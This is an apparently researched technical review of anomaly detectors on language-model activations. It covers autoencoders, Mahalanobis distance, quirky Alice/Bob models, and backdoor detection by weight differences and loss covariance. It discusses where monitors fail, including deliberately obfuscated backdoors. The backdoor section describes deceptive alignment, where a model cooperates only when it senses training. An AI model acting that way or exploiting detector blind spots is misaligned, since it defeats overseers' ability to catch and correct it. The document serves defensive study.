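An anomaly can be hard to detect by its distance from the mean when activations have thousands of dimensions. For 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance from the mean averages 4,096 and has a standard deviation of about 91. An anomaly shifted by three standard deviations in each of five directions raises that average by only 45, about half a standard deviation. If an encoder kept those five directions among 32, the squared distance would average 32 with a standard deviation of 8, and the same shift would be obvious. If the encoder dropped them, the shift would not affect the latent distance.

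This Gaussian picture is idealised, but *Trust The Typical* (2026) found a close match in 10,000 embeddings of safe text, each a vector of 1,024 numbers that summarises a text. The embeddings' distances from their mean almost exactly followed the distribution expected for independent Gaussian coordinates.

Trusted examples are also scarce relative to the size of the network. An encoder with 4,096 inputs, 512 hidden units and 32 latent numbers has about 2.1 million weights, and a matching decoder has about the same number. With 10,000 examples, such a network could memorise much of its training data. To limit this, the operator can stop training when the error on held-back trusted prompts starts to rise, which requires no anomalous examples. The operator can also reduce the activations to the few hundred principal directions with the most variance before training, but this may discard the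 directions in which anomalies differ from trusted activations.

The operator can then train a shrink autoencoder (with weight decay on the decoder) or a Deep SVDD network on the activations, just as they would on network records or images.

### Scoring new inputs and setting the threshold

At test time, each input goes through the same steps, using the means and standard deviations from the trusted prompts. The anomaly score can combine latent distance and reconstruction error, as Denouden and colleagues did for images. Bouman and Heskes advise checking whether a trained autoencoder also accurately reconstructs points outside the normal range. The operator can do this without anomalous examples by decoding latent vectors far from the normal region and running the results back through the autoencoder.

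If the operator uses 1,000 held-back prompts to set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, the actual rate could easily be between 0.5% and 1.7% because of sampling error, even if future normal inputs resemble the trusted ones. If they don't, the rate could be far higher.

### What detectors on hidden states have achieved

Chen and colleagues ran the closest test of this design. For each of their six models, they collected about 206,000 safe examples, fitted the detectors on 80% of them and kept the rest for testing. The anomalies were harmful requests, hateful text and jailbreak attacks. Attacks that the model correctly refused counted as safe. The table gives the range of results over the six models.

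| Detector | AUROC | Anomalies caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.39–0.67 | 2–12% |
| Deep SVDD variant with several centres | 0.55–0.71 | 13–43% |
| One-class SVM | 0.76–0.89 | 19–69% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.76–0.91 | 26–64% |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.78–0.94 | 34–73% |
| Sparse features, distance to cluster centre | 0.76–0.94 | 26–68% |
| Sparse features, reconstruction error | 0.79–0.92 | 36–72% |
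| Linear classifier trained on labelled anomalies | 0.97–0.99 | 88–96% |

Deep SVDD did worst by a wide margin, even though the researchers used labelled anomalies to choose its settings by AUROC. Its average AUROC was below 0.5 on three of the six models, and on some models its results varied greatly between random seeds.

Deep SVDD's training is a more likely cause of its poor result than the one Chen and colleagues propose. They argue that a single compressed representation can't capture structure that varies between kinds of input, but Mahalanobis distance also uses a single centre, on the same activations, and did far better. Mahalanobis distance keeps every direction and is most sensitive to those where normal data hardly varies, while Deep SVDD rewards a network for ignoring differences. A shrink autoencoder might share part of this weakness, since its bottleneck and penalty favour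 directions with high variance. Mahalanobis distance on the same activations is therefore the baseline it would have to beat.

The good results also depended on the test data resembling the trusted data. Chen and colleagues added two harmless datasets that were absent from training, one of sentence completions and one of conversations with an assistant. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe inputs, the cluster-distance detector flagged between 12% and 92% of these, depending on the model. Recalibrating each cluster's scores reduced this to at most about 4%, but the method was then no longer one-class, because recalibration used roughly 3,100 labelled anomalies (1% of the total).

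*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes the same failure in an autoencoder trained on harmless image-and-text embeddings. Its reconstruction errors on an unfamiliar medical dataset overlapped heavily with those on attacks. Adding a second autoencoder trained on malicious data raised the AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915.

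An autoencoder can work very well if its inputs already isolate the relevant information. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) first trained a linear classifier at each layer to estimate how unsafe an input was, using 100 pairs of safe and openly harmful inputs. The classifiers turned each input into a short list of probabilities, one per layer. They then trained an ordinary autoencoder on the lists from 320 safe inputs and used its reconstruction error as the score. The average AUROC over six kinds of attack absent from the training data was between 0.97 and 0.98 on all three models they tested.

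When Liang and colleagues fed the autoencoder raw activations from all layers instead, performance fell further than with any other change they tried. The classifiers therefore seem to account for most of the method's performance, and they need labelled unsafe inputs, though no attacks. The threshold was also lenient: it was set at the 90th percentile using about 100 safe examples, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

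A very small trusted set can be enough for an easy task. In *Conversational Context Classification*, Pan (2026) used 20 statements about AI to fit one-class SVMs to the hidden states of two models with about 3 billion parameters each. At some layers, the SVMs were very good at separating questions about AI from unrelated requests, such as one for a margarita recipe. But the test had only ten examples of each kind, and Pan used labelled off-topic examples to set the threshold.

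Hallucinations, meaning fluent but false answers, are a different kind of target. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapted scores for unfamiliar inputs to next-token prediction and report strong accuracy on reasoning tasks without training a detector. However, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect how a model recalls information rather than whether the result is true. When false answers came from the same recall process as correct ones, existing detectors scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on Llama. Such answers do not meet the definition of a mechanistic anomaly, because the model reached them in the usual way, so a detector should not flag them.

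### Sparse autoencoders trained without the anomaly

The two sparse-feature detectors in the table rely on a sparse autoencoder, which has more latent entries than inputs. For 4,096 activations, Chen and colleagues used 16,384 entries, but a penalty left only about 100 of them nonzero for a typical input. Each entry, or feature, adds its own direction to the reconstruction and ideally stands for one recognisable concept, such as French text. Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary.

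One objection is that nothing in normal data would lead a dictionary to learn a feature that occurs only in anomalies. If a backdoor adds a new direction to the activations, no dictionary entry will represent it.

The missing feature might still show up as poor reconstruction, because the decoder has no direction for rebuilding that part of the vector. An ordinary autoencoder gives the same signal and may be easier to train. Its bottleneck is based on the assumption that a few latent numbers can describe normal data, whereas a sparse autoencoder is based on the assumption that a few features can. Each reconstructs poorly whatever doesn't fit its assumption, so which works better depends on the anomaly.

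A dictionary with four times as many directions as activations can usually approximate a new direction by mixing unrelated features, so good reconstruction wouldn't prove that nothing is missing from the dictionary, either. In that case, the warning sign would be an unusual combination of features.

Suppose a legal-text feature is active in 5% of 100,000 trusted prompts and a chess feature in 2%. If the two were independent, about 100 prompts would activate both. If none does, a new prompt that activates both is surprising. But 16,384 features form 134 million pairs, and a prompt with 100 active features contains 4,950 of them. Many ordinary prompts will include a pair that never occurred in the trusted set, so a detector has to weigh how surprising each pair's absence is. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) instead looks for unusual patterns across layers, by training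 a small model on how features change from one layer to the next.

If unlabelled untrusted inputs are available, the operator can train the dictionary on them too and use the trusted set only to learn which features are normal. The operator can then treat any feature that is active only on untrusted inputs as suspicious. This works only if the anomaly is common enough in the untrusted data for the dictionary to learn a feature for it. The detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* used dictionaries trained on the base model, before fine-tuning introduced the behaviour to be detected.

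Chen and colleagues trained their dictionaries on safe activations alone, so their results bear on the objection. Over the five larger models, the mean AUROC was 0.904 for distance to a cluster centre and 0.909 for reconstruction error. Without a dictionary, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.893 and the mixture of Gaussians 0.903. Detection therefore worked without dedicated features, but the dictionary added very little. The test was also easier than detecting a backdoor would be, because the safe set included refusals of the same kinds of attack.

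Within each cluster, safe and unsafe inputs activated nearly the same features and differed mainly in how strongly they activated them. That seems to count against looking for unfamiliar features or combinations. However, the comparison covered only the features most often active on safe data, so it left out the rare ones, where an unfamiliar pattern would be most likely to appear.

### Anchoring concepts while the model trains

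All these detectors leave the monitored model unchanged. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) instead shapes a model's activations during training so that a chosen concept ends up in a known place.

The method scales each activation vector to length 1, giving a vector ẑ, and adds two kinds of term to the ordinary training loss. A separation term averages (ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of examples. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, but a pair at 0.9 contributes almost nothing, so the term pushes apart only vectors that nearly coincide. An anchor term, 1 − ẑ · v, pulls labelled examples of the concept towards a fixed direction v. The rest of the loss determines where unlabelled examples end up.

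The experiments used tiny autoencoders that compress colours, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five numbers. Here the autoencoder is the model under study and not a detector. Fraser and Wielopolski anchored red to the first axis using about 83 noisy labels among 96,064 training samples. To suppress red in a trained network, they subtracted the part of each vector that pointed along the axis:

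ẑ′ = ẑ − (ẑ · v)v.

The mean squared error on red rose from almost zero to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if red came out as mid-grey. The error didn't change for lime and purple, and it rose slightly for yellow and magenta, which contain some red. This was the best of 60 training runs, but suppression was similarly selective in the others.

Permanent removal was harder because setting the weights for the red axis to zero damaged cyan as much as red. The network had used the opposite end of the axis for cyan. In a second design, extra terms pushed all colours off the axis early in training and let red return later. Deleting the axis then removed red and left cyan intact.

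A later post, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, names transformers, the architecture behind current language models, as the most pressing next test. One open question is whether a transformer could bypass an anchored concept, for example by carrying the same information through its residual connections.

Even if anchoring works in language models, it solves a different problem from one-class detection. Anchoring deception requires naming it in advance and labelling examples of it, and the reading along its axis then works like a supervised classifier. An unforeseen backdoor has no label or axis, and the loss doesn't determine where its activations will go. A one-class detector needs no description of the anomaly, but for the same reason it can't distinguish a backdoor from something new but harmless.

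### When anomalies are rare

Suppose a model handles a million inputs, ten of which are anomalies. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches nine of the ten. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990 inputs, so only nine of its roughly 10,000 alarms are real. At two minutes per alarm, checking them all would take more than 330 hours.

In general, if a fraction p of inputs are anomalies, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

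pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Raising d to 100% would add one real alarm and leave the workload unchanged. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about nine in a million. An operator couldn't reliably set a threshold for that rate even with 100,000 held-out trusted prompts, because on average fewer than one of them would score above it.

The detectors that Chen and colleagues tested fall well short of this. Their highest detection rate without labelled anomalies was 73%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. On the same million inputs, a detector with those rates would catch about seven anomalies and raise about 50,000 false alarms. If a tenth of the inputs came from an unfamiliar but harmless domain, the rates they measured for their cluster-distance detector imply 12,000 to 92,000 false alarms from that tenth alone.

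A second check on the flagged inputs would reduce false alarms. If it also caught 90% of anomalies at a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 100 false alarms and eight real anomalies would remain. The number of false alarms would fall much less if both checks reacted to the same odd but harmless prompts.

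## The quirky language model experiments

A jailbreak attack usually reads differently from an ordinary request, so a detector can flag it without picking up anything unusual in how the model processed it. "Quirky" language models allow a closer test of whether a detector responds to unusual processing. A quirky model answers the same question either correctly or by a faulty rule, depending on a name in the prompt, and the detector has to flag the prompts on which the model uses the faulty rule.

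Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built the first quirky language models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned existing models on twelve sets of questions with two possible answers, giving correct answers when the prompt named Alice and answers from a rule that is right only some of the time when it named Bob.

| Dataset | Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
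| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Yes if the first digit is one too high |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Yes if it is east of Greenwich |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Yes if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| NLI (natural language inference) | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Depends on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" |
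| SciQ | Is this the answer to a science question? | Yes if the answer appears in the accompanying passage |

Subtraction, multiplication, squaring and modular addition use the same rule as addition. The last two datasets contain questions about capital cities and about who wrote particular books.

Each question also has a difficulty rating. The detector's trusted set contained only Alice's easiest questions, and the detector had to distinguish Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest. Mallen and colleagues trained linear classifiers (probes) on every layer's activations and measured the Mahalanobis distance of the probes' combined outputs. The average AUROC was as high as 0.95.

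### More names

A detector could have achieved that score just by checking whether "Alice" was missing, because every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomaly contained "Bob". In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the last twelve of each kind. The test names were therefore all new to the detector, but the monitored models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, had been fine-tuned on all 32.

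With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the extra names lowered the AUROC, often by a lot, or left it unchanged on every dataset except modular addition. EleutherAI, the research group behind both projects, measured 0.57 on NLI and 0.69 on Sentiment with the new names, compared with about 0.99 and 1.00 for the original detector. The prompts and features had also changed, so the names may not explain the whole difference.

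The new names make the shortcut harder but don't remove it. To behave differently for two groups of names, a model has to represent which group a name belongs to, and a detector may respond to that instead of to the faulty rule. Mistral never properly learned the quirk on modular addition, yet the best detectors still separated Alice-like from Bob-like prompts almost perfectly. The detectors may have responded only to the names, though Mistral may instead have computed two different things, both badly.

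Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 for Mistral on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, compared with 0.790 on questions where they disagree. The detector was clearly doing more than spotting wrong answers, which is what mechanistic anomaly detection aims for. But a detector that responded to the names would behave the same way, so this result doesn't settle the matter either.

### Features and scores

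Johnston and colleagues tried several kinds of features besides residual-stream activations. The most distinctive came from attribution patching, which estimates how the model's answer would change if one internal activation were different. Let S be the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", a the output of one attention head, and a′ that head's average output. The estimated effect of replacing a with a′ is

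ΔS ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂S/∂a.

One backward pass gives the gradients for all the heads, so there is no need to rerun the model for each replacement. Both models have 32 heads, and so 32 effects, per layer. The idea was that where Alice and Bob disagree, some internal change should switch the model from one answer to the other, and the effects might reveal that change. A variant called probe shift also measures how the same replacements affect a probe that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer.

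Two further kinds of features came from networks trained on activations from the Llama model before it was fine-tuned. The first network was a sparse autoencoder. The simplest score for its features, called L₀ distance, is the number of features that are active on a test prompt but were never active on the trusted set. The second was a normalising flow, an invertible network trained to map activations to a simple standard distribution.

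The table gives mean AUROCs over the datasets, first for the online setting, which uses only trusted data, and then for the offline setting, which also uses unlabelled test inputs.

| Features | Score | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | LOF | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | Online | 0.827 | 0.639 |
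| Attribution | LOF | Online | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | LOF | Online | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder | L₀ distance | Online | – | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis | Online | – | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow | Density | Online | – | 0.581 |
| Activations | Quantum entropy | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations | Likelihood ratio | Offline | 0.828 | – |
| Activations | Mixture of two Gaussians | Offline | 0.778 | – |

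Small differences in this table mean little. For Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, EleutherAI's earlier update reports 0.871 and the paper reports 0.816, a larger gap than that between most of the online methods.

Two methods only loosely tied to the model's processing did much worse. One added the words "One answer is no" to a prompt, repeated the question, and measured how much the model's answer changed. Its mean AUROC on Mistral was 0.506. The other trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, in the hope that Bob's answers would look like misconceptions inside the model. It reached 0.642.

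### Learning from the test inputs

The best detector on both models was quantum entropy, which Johnston and colleagues adapted from a defence against poisoned training data. It first whitens the activations, rotating and rescaling them so that the trusted set has a variance of 1 in every direction. If the test inputs vary much more than that in some direction, something there has probably changed.

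Let h be a whitened test vector, measured from the trusted mean, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the whitened test inputs. In the form that *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) uses, the score is essentially

s(h) = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(β(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)).

Here ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of the weights Q gives to the directions. With β = 0, all directions have equal weight, and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions. As β grows, the score approaches the squared distance along the single direction in which the test inputs vary most.

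Suppose there are 100 dimensions, and half the test inputs are anomalies that differ from the rest by a shift of 4 in one direction. Normal inputs have a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 100, with a standard deviation of 14, so the 16 that the shift adds is easy to miss. The test inputs have a variance of 5 in the shifted direction and 1 in all the others, so β = 4 gives the shifted direction about 55 times the weight of any other. With these weights, normal inputs score about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the shift adds 5.7.

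This works because the anomalies are common. If they made up 1% of the test inputs, the variance in the shifted direction would be only about 1.16. In a batch of 1,000 inputs, sampling error alone produces directions with a variance of about 1.7, so the score would probably emphasise one of those instead. The quirky test sets also suit the method because Bob follows a single rule in each dataset, so his prompts may all shift the activations in the same direction, whereas anomalies of many different kinds would not.

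An offline detector also can't stop the first anomaly, because it needs a batch of inputs before it can flag any of them. Access to the test inputs is not enough by itself to improve detection. The other two offline methods, which compare a Gaussian fitted to trusted data with one fitted to test data, did no better on Mistral than the local outlier factor did online.

### Arithmetic and the other tasks

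Results differ sharply between tasks, which the averages do not show. The next table gives AUROCs after combining anomaly scores across layers. The Mistral figures for Mahalanobis distance come from EleutherAI's earlier update, and a dagger marks cases where the model failed to learn the quirk.

| Dataset | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, quantum entropy |
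|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000† | 1.000† | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | – | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.517† | 0.622† |
| Population | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.491 | 0.538 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.975 | 0.541 | 0.789 |
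| NLI | 0.568 | 0.814 | 0.532† | 0.571† |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.637 | 0.365† | 0.386† |

Combining layers greatly improved detection on some tasks. On Sentiment, quantum entropy averaged 0.746 across Mistral's individual layers and reached 0.975 with the layers combined. This is encouraging for an operator who has no labelled anomalies to help choose a layer.

On Llama, Mahalanobis distance averages 0.99 on the arithmetic tasks and 0.49 on the other five. Three of those five had nothing to detect, because Llama answered in much the same way for both groups of names. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but their reported Llama means, 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.791 for quantum entropy, include all ten tasks. Without the three, the means rise to 0.857 and 0.904. Part of Llama's apparent disadvantage against Mistral therefore comes from including these three tasks.

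The real detection failures on Llama are Population and Sentiment, where the model followed Bob's rule but Mahalanobis distance scored close to 0.5. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that Llama was less confident than Mistral on the non-arithmetic tasks and leaned towards the correct answer even for Bob-like names. Weak quirks can't fully explain the failures, since Johnston and colleagues found a strong quirk but poor detection on Sentiment.

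### When easy and hard questions have different answers

In Population and SciQ, a question's difficulty is accidentally correlated with its correct answer. Population's difficulty ratings are higher for smaller cities, so the trusted set contains only cities above the threshold, where the correct answer is yes, while Alice's test questions are all about small towns, where it is no. In SciQ, the correct answer is yes for over 99% of the easy questions and no for over 99% of the hard ones. Johnston and colleagues kept both datasets to see how this flaw would affect the detectors.

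A shift like this can reverse a detector's ranking. When Alice and Bob disagree on a hard SciQ question, Alice nearly always answers no, so Bob answers yes, as the model did throughout the trusted set. A detector that responds to the answer will rate Bob as more normal than Alice. One of EleutherAI's detectors for Mistral, which applied the local outlier factor to probe-shift features, scored 0.079 on these questions and 0.587 on SciQ questions where the two agree.

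The same reasoning predicts an inversion on Population, but the same detector scored 0.881 there when Alice and Bob disagreed. EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations at layer 16 suggest that this is because the shift in difficulty left the direction that separates normal from anomalous prompts largely intact. That direction has the most variance, while easy and hard prompts separate mainly along the direction with the second most. Since Mistral scored 1.000 on Population despite the shift, the shift alone can't explain Llama's 0.491 either.

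### Do different detectors find the same anomalies?

Datasets that were easy for one detector were usually easy for the others. Johnston and colleagues found that, across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor on activations and 0.99 with those of L₀ distance on sparse autoencoder features. They take this as a sign that activation-based detectors mostly draw the same distinctions.

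The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because they are calculated from performance on whole datasets rather than scores on individual prompts. Suppose two detectors both score 1.0 on half the datasets and around 0.5 on the rest, where their results vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their correlation would still be 0.98, even though they have nothing in common beyond both doing well on arithmetic.

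Attribution features behaved differently. The local outlier factor on attribution effects had a correlation of only 0.60 with the reference detector. On NLI with Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 on attribution effects and 0.513 on activations. On Sentiment, the order reversed, with 0.432 on attribution effects and 0.658 on activations.

EleutherAI's simple attempts to combine activations with attributions brought no overall gain, even though the two signals have different weaknesses. Joining the two sets of features gave a Mahalanobis score of 0.468 on NLI, compared with 0.908 for attribution alone. The thousands of activations may have obscured the useful signal in the 32 attribution effects. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes that none of the attribution methods consistently beat methods that use only activations.

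The attribution features may also have missed the relevant part of the model. EleutherAI swapped activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts and found that, on several datasets, a connection between the last two feed-forward blocks seemed to play a large part in the switch between Alice's and Bob's behaviour. Replacing the outputs of attention heads can't reveal such a connection. Finding it required known examples of Bob's behaviour, which an anomaly detector doesn't have.

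### How far apart the two groups are

What best predicted the success of Mahalanobis distance was how far apart the activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts lay. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / Tr(Σ),

the squared distance between the two group means divided by the total variance of the activations. At layers with S below 0.01, the detector never did well. At layers with S above 0.1, it rarely did badly, except on SciQ.

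The earlier example with 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates gives similar values. At S = 0.01, the two means are about 6.4 standard deviations apart, so a classifier trained on labelled examples could separate the groups almost perfectly. But Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of only about 0.62. At S = 0.1, its AUROC is above 0.99.

Poor detection therefore doesn't imply that the activations lack the necessary information. The information may be concentrated in one direction and obscured by the others when a distance is taken over all of them. Quantum entropy's gains on Sentiment are consistent with this, since the method looks for that direction in the test inputs. However, an operator can't compute S in advance, because doing so requires knowing which prompts are anomalous. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs no labels, but the variance of the model's outputs was only modestly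 related to S.

### Would a regularised latent space help?

Neither the paper nor the updates tested a shrink autoencoder, Deep SVDD or any other method that pulls normal data into a small latent region. On arithmetic, such a method could hardly improve on Mahalanobis distance. On the other tasks, it would have to discard most directions but keep the one that separates Alice from Bob, and the trusted set contains no examples of Bob from which to identify it.

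The closest thing to a test is a variant of Mahalanobis distance that uses only the top principal components, the same directions a plain linear autoencoder keeps. For Mistral, this compression raised the AUROC from 0.568 to 0.673 on NLI and from 0.687 to 0.760 on Sentiment. It lowered the AUROC from 0.988 to 0.754 on Hemisphere and from 0.595 to 0.367 on SciQ, with smaller drops on three other datasets and no change on two. Compression can evidently help when it happens to keep the right directions. A nonlinear encoder with a shrink penalty might keep better ones, though nothing in its loss favours them.

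The other changes of representation do not look promising. Mahalanobis distance on the outputs of the normalising flow scored 0.737 on Llama, compared with 0.741 on raw activations, and EleutherAI found that the two scores were also close on individual datasets. However, the flow and the sparse autoencoder were trained on the original model, so an encoder trained on the quirky model's activations might do somewhat better. It would have little training data, because the datasets were small compared with the number of activations.

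### The limits of toy triggers

Researchers use artificial quirks because, as Keenan and colleagues note, they can't reliably obtain models that reason abnormally without being made to. Erik Jenner warns that all benchmarks with known answers may be bad stand-ins for realistic cases, and that it may be hard to tell whether they are. In the quirky models, an explicit name triggers the behaviour, and fine-tuning has taught the model exactly what that name means. A model that behaved badly without being deliberately trained to might have no such trigger, and its anomalies might not share a direction in activation space.

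Narrow fine-tuning may also make a model's internals unusually easy to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals. The average change in activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed this trace. The study did not include the quirky models, and a trace that is the same for Alice and Bob wouldn't help a detector tell them apart. Still, the results suggest that internal differences in narrowly fine-tuned models may be stronger than those from broader training.

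The successes on arithmetic are therefore weak evidence that the same detectors would catch an unplanned anomaly. The failures on Llama are more informative, because the detectors often missed when the model followed a faulty rule, even though the task was simple and the trigger was explicit. After those results, EleutherAI lowered the priority of this work and said it might return to it with a substantially new approach.

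## Backdoored models and attribution to trusted examples

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern in a photograph or a tag in a prompt. Whoever planted the backdoor can add the trigger to any input and check from the output whether it worked, so each test example has a reliable label. This was not always true for the quirky models, because some of them never learned the faulty rule.

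*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when subtle cues suggest that it is in training and stops when they are missing. The analogy is imperfect because the trigger in the paper's formal version is a random input that an attacker has to build the backdoor around, whereas in a deceptively aligned model both the trigger and the behaviour would come out of training.

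They also prove, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient detector can catch every backdoor in a rich enough class of functions, even if it can read the whole function. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the functions used in the proof, so a detector may still work on the backdoors that occur in practice.

### When abnormal processing leaves ordinary activations

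All latent-space detectors rely on the assumption that abnormal mechanisms leave unusual activations. This often holds for ordinary backdoors, and *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier studies in which triggers caused abnormal activations. However, people can deliberately build models that violate the assumption.

The assumption can also fail when nobody is trying to hide an anomaly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance on the classifier's features had an AUROC of only 0.537, because the network had never needed to tell dogs from cats. If the classifier labels a dog "cat" using its usual cat features, the dog is an unusual input but not a mechanistic anomaly,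 so a detector may be right not to flag it.

They also found that, for both kinds of anomaly, restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful principal components raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but choosing those components required examples of the anomalies. Components that worked well for one set of anomalies made detection worse on others.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports a similar problem in a backdoored language model. The leading principal components separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included ten. The paper's method instead takes its directions from the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' weights. It flags an input if its activations along any of these directions fall outside the range seen in ordinary traffic.

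This caught 93% to 100% of triggered prompts with under 1% false alarms. But the operator needs the original model, and a backdoor already present in the original would not show up in the difference. With the fine-tuned weights alone, results ranged from perfect to near chance.

### Comparing how losses move

Keenan and colleagues avoid activations altogether. Their method, functional attribution, measures how far the model's behaviour on trusted examples can account for its behaviour on a new input. It builds on influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The classical influence of an example z on some quantity φ, such as the loss on another example, is

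−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Here ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights, and ℓ(z) is the loss on z. H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction of weight space. In neural networks the loss is completely flat in many directions, so H has no inverse. For large models, H is also too big to compute.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse Hessian with sampling. They draw many sets of weights near the trained ones and take the negative covariance of the two losses across the draws. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, use the same covariance, without the minus sign, to compare any two inputs. In a small transformer that had learned modular addition and division, the covariance was close to zero for inputs from different tasks and much larger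 for inputs from the same task.

Functional attribution turns this into a detector:

1. Run the model on every trusted and test input, and record its answers.
2. Change the weights slightly, by combining a step that lowers the loss on a separate batch of trusted examples, a pull back towards the original weights w\*, and random noise.
3. Compute the loss on every input at the new weights, measured against the answer recorded in step 1.
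4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 one or two thousand times, to get a list of losses for each input.
5. Compare the test input's list with those of the trusted examples, and flag the input if they don't move together.

Using the model's own answers means that test inputs need no labels. For a test input x with recorded answer ŷ and trusted examples zᵢ, the score is

s(x) = Aggᵢ Cov[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)],

where Agg is a way of combining the covariances, such as an average. The weights w come from a distribution proportional to exp(−βL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²), where L is the loss on trusted examples. The constants β and γ control how strongly sampling favours a low loss and weights close to the original. Unlike the earlier anomaly scores, a low value here indicates an anomaly.

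Raw covariance can mislead. Suppose that over five draws a trusted image has losses of 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4, in hundredths. A clean test image has losses of 2, 4, 2, 6 and 6, and a triggered one has 20, 50, 10, 20 and 50. The clean image follows the trusted one much more closely, but its covariance with the trusted image is only 3, compared with 10 for the triggered image, whose losses vary far more. Correlation ranks them correctly, at 0.95 for the clean image and 0.34 for the triggered one.

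Keenan and colleagues therefore use correlation by default. They also try the concordance correlation coefficient, which falls when two lists differ in mean or spread. In this example, it gives 0.80 and 0.02. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022), an earlier study of attacks on training data, also found that rescaling greatly improved influence estimates.

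### Sharp and flat directions

The theoretical argument for the method concerns directions in weight space. Moving the weights in a sharp direction quickly raises the loss on trusted examples, while moving them in a flat direction hardly affects it. A backdoor has to leave performance on clean inputs intact, so it should lie mostly in flat directions. If the random weights are roughly Gaussian, the covariance between two losses is approximately

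Σ gᵢhᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ).

Here λᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss in direction i, and gᵢ and hᵢ are the slopes of the two losses in that direction. If a trusted example's loss changes only along sharp directions and a triggered input's loss only along flat ones, every term is zero. Adam and colleagues prove a related result for tasks that use entirely separate weights, but they doubt that the separation is this complete in real networks.

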